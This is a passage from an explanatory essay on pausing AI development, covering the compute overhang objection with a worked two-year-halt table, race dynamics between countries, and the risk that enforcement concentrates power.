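Whole brain emulation, or running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, would avoid the slowness of biology. Carlsmith thinks scientists are still quite far from an emulation that people could trust as they trust a human. He cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem, so a large increase in effort could help a lot. Even so, he expects emulation to take longer than building AI systems capable of alignment research.

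The kind of halt people need depends on how they plan to end it. Human enhancement would take well over a decade, so anyone relying on it has to make research restrictions work. Automated safety research might need only a few years of limits on compute, but powerful models would have to keep running during that time. Carlsmith also considers never building superintelligence, but he thinks this would be a serious mistake and that no halt would be reliable enough to make it possible.

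### The overhang objection

An overhang is unused potential, in chips or methods, that builds up during a halt and that developers could use at once when it ends. Critics argue that it makes a halt less useful, or even dangerous:

1. Factories go on making AI chips, and researchers go on finding better methods, but nobody may combine them in a large training run.
2. The gap between the best model that exists and the best model that somebody could train gets wider every year.
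3. When the halt ends, a developer can use several years' worth of improvements in its first big run.
4. Capability jumps. Nobody has studied the models that would have come in between, and society has had no chance to adapt to them.
5. If the halt ends because somebody breaks it, the developer making the jump may be unusually careless. By then it will have more rivals, because others have caught up.

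Carlsmith includes this among the ways that restraint could do harm, and worries mainly that civilisation won't have adapted to the built-up progress. The argument is most persuasive when the halt collapses without warning and the first developers to take advantage are the ones who had prepared to break it.

The AI Futures Project warns that companies might generate a lot of training data before a pause and use it once the pause ends. During the pause, people would also keep making existing models cheaper to run.

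A two-year halt starting at the end of 2026 gives a rough idea of how large the jump might be. The world would have about 53 million H100-equivalents at the start. If chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would have about 340 million two years later, or 6.4 times as many. Suppose that better methods and data normally cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold a year, but only about 3.2-fold during a halt, and 1.8-fold if research is also restricted. In the strict version of the halt, factories stop making chips and 10% of the existing ones fail each year. The figures in the table are for a frontier run that uses the same share of the world's chips before and after the halt.

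| After two years | No halt | Halt, chips and research continue | Halt, both restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, compared with the start | 6.4× | 6.4× | 0.8× |
| Gain from methods and data | 100× | 10× | 3.2× |
| Effective compute of the largest possible run | 640× | 64× | 2.6× |
| Normal progress released at once | none | 15.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Remaining delay | none | 8.5 months | 20.5 months |

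Without a halt, effective compute grows about 25-fold a year, so a 64-fold jump is 15.5 months of normal progress in one step. As the objection predicts, a two-year halt then delays the most capable models by only eight and a half months, and people lose the chance to study the models in between.

The general formula for the delay that remains after a halt of *T* years is

delay = *T* · (1 − *b* / *g*)

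where *g* is the logarithm of the normal yearly growth in effective compute and *b* is the logarithm of the yearly build-up during the halt. If *b* is as large as *g*, the halt gains no lasting delay at all. This result depends less than one might expect on the disputed rate of progress. If the compute needed normally fell only threefold a year, and a halt again halved the logarithm of that rate, the jump would contain about 17.5 months of normal progress.

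The table also supports the main reply to the objection, that a halt slows the build-up. Even if chip production and research continue, the largest possible run at the end has a tenth of the effective compute it would have had without a halt. The build-up could be smaller still, because companies would have less reason to buy chips they couldn't use for training. If chip sales stayed at their 2026 level, the jump would equal about a year of normal progress. With both production and research restricted, it would shrink to three and a half months. So the objection is strong against a halt that only stops large training runs, but rather weak if the halt also controls chips and research.

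The table probably exaggerates how suddenly the progress would arrive. A large training run takes months, and some methods that worked in small experiments would fail in a big one. The table's assumed rates of improvement in methods also come from developers catching up to existing capabilities, and new progress at the frontier might be slower. But a developer could put far more of its hardware into one run. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had nearly twelve times the computing power needed to repeat Grok 4's training in 100 days. That capacity doesn't depend on a halt, but a company rushing to overtake its rivals after one could use it.

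Governments that ended a halt deliberately could avoid most of the jump by raising the cap on effective compute in steps and testing the new models after each increase. Three fourfold increases, for example, would release a 64-fold overhang. Carlsmith favours something like this. He would keep the controls at every new level of capability and let developers continue once they had met the safety standard for that level, rather than have a single pause after which the race resumes as before.

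A gradual release is possible only if the authorities are still in charge when the halt ends. If a government left the agreement after an election or a coup, it could start a large training run immediately, and other governments would be under pressure to do the same. The size of the overhang would then determine how much progress came at once. This is a good reason to restrict chip production from the beginning, even though the restriction would do little to stop small actors in its first year.

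### Restraint and power

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, supports serious efforts to restrain AI and rejects the view that rival countries are bound to race. In his example, a country faces a 50% risk of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, a 60% risk if its rival does, and a 10% risk if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the country has a reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth that. So both countries can be content to wait, as long as each believes the other is waiting.

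As costs fall, it gets harder for each participant in a halt to believe that the others are holding back. Secret research is so hard to rule out that Carlsmith fears rival governments would each pursue it, expecting the other to do the same. Falling costs also increase the number of actors who have to hold back. If each is 95% likely to do so, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 90% for two actors and 36% for twenty.

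Checking that a new model is safe creates a similar problem. Within one country, a company can show its methods to a regulator that keeps them secret from competitors. But an international body would employ people from rival countries, and each government would expect its secrets to leak. If they did, secret projects would get better methods and catch up sooner, so allowing safe progress could make the agreement end sooner. Governments could share everything openly, as *AI 2040* proposes, but the leading country would then give up its advantage in methods. They could instead approve no new models, but then they would have no way to end the halt gradually.

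Carlsmith's most prominent worry is that enforcement would concentrate power. He thinks a national regulator could oversee AI without building it, much as one can approve aircraft without building any. But no neutral authority exists above the great powers. They might merge their AI projects into one, or a single country might use military superiority to impose the limits on everyone else. Whoever controlled the joint project or had that superiority would be very hard to resist.

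Falling costs make this worse, because enforcers have to watch more people and smaller machines every year. Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to rule out secret research much more frightening than inspections of large data centres. Splitting oversight between several bodies, making their work public and giving their powers an expiry date would reduce the danger. An expiry date also limits how long the halt can last without fresh consent.

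An AI race could concentrate power too. The AI Futures Project expects that if companies managed to align superintelligence, a tiny group of people might effectively control the only such systems for some months. Carlsmith accepts that an unrestrained race carries this kind of risk, and that a halt could give countries time to build safeguards against it. But he worries that democracies might lose their lead over authoritarian states by holding back, and he would be willing to abandon a particular form of restraint if its harms came to outweigh the danger it prevents.
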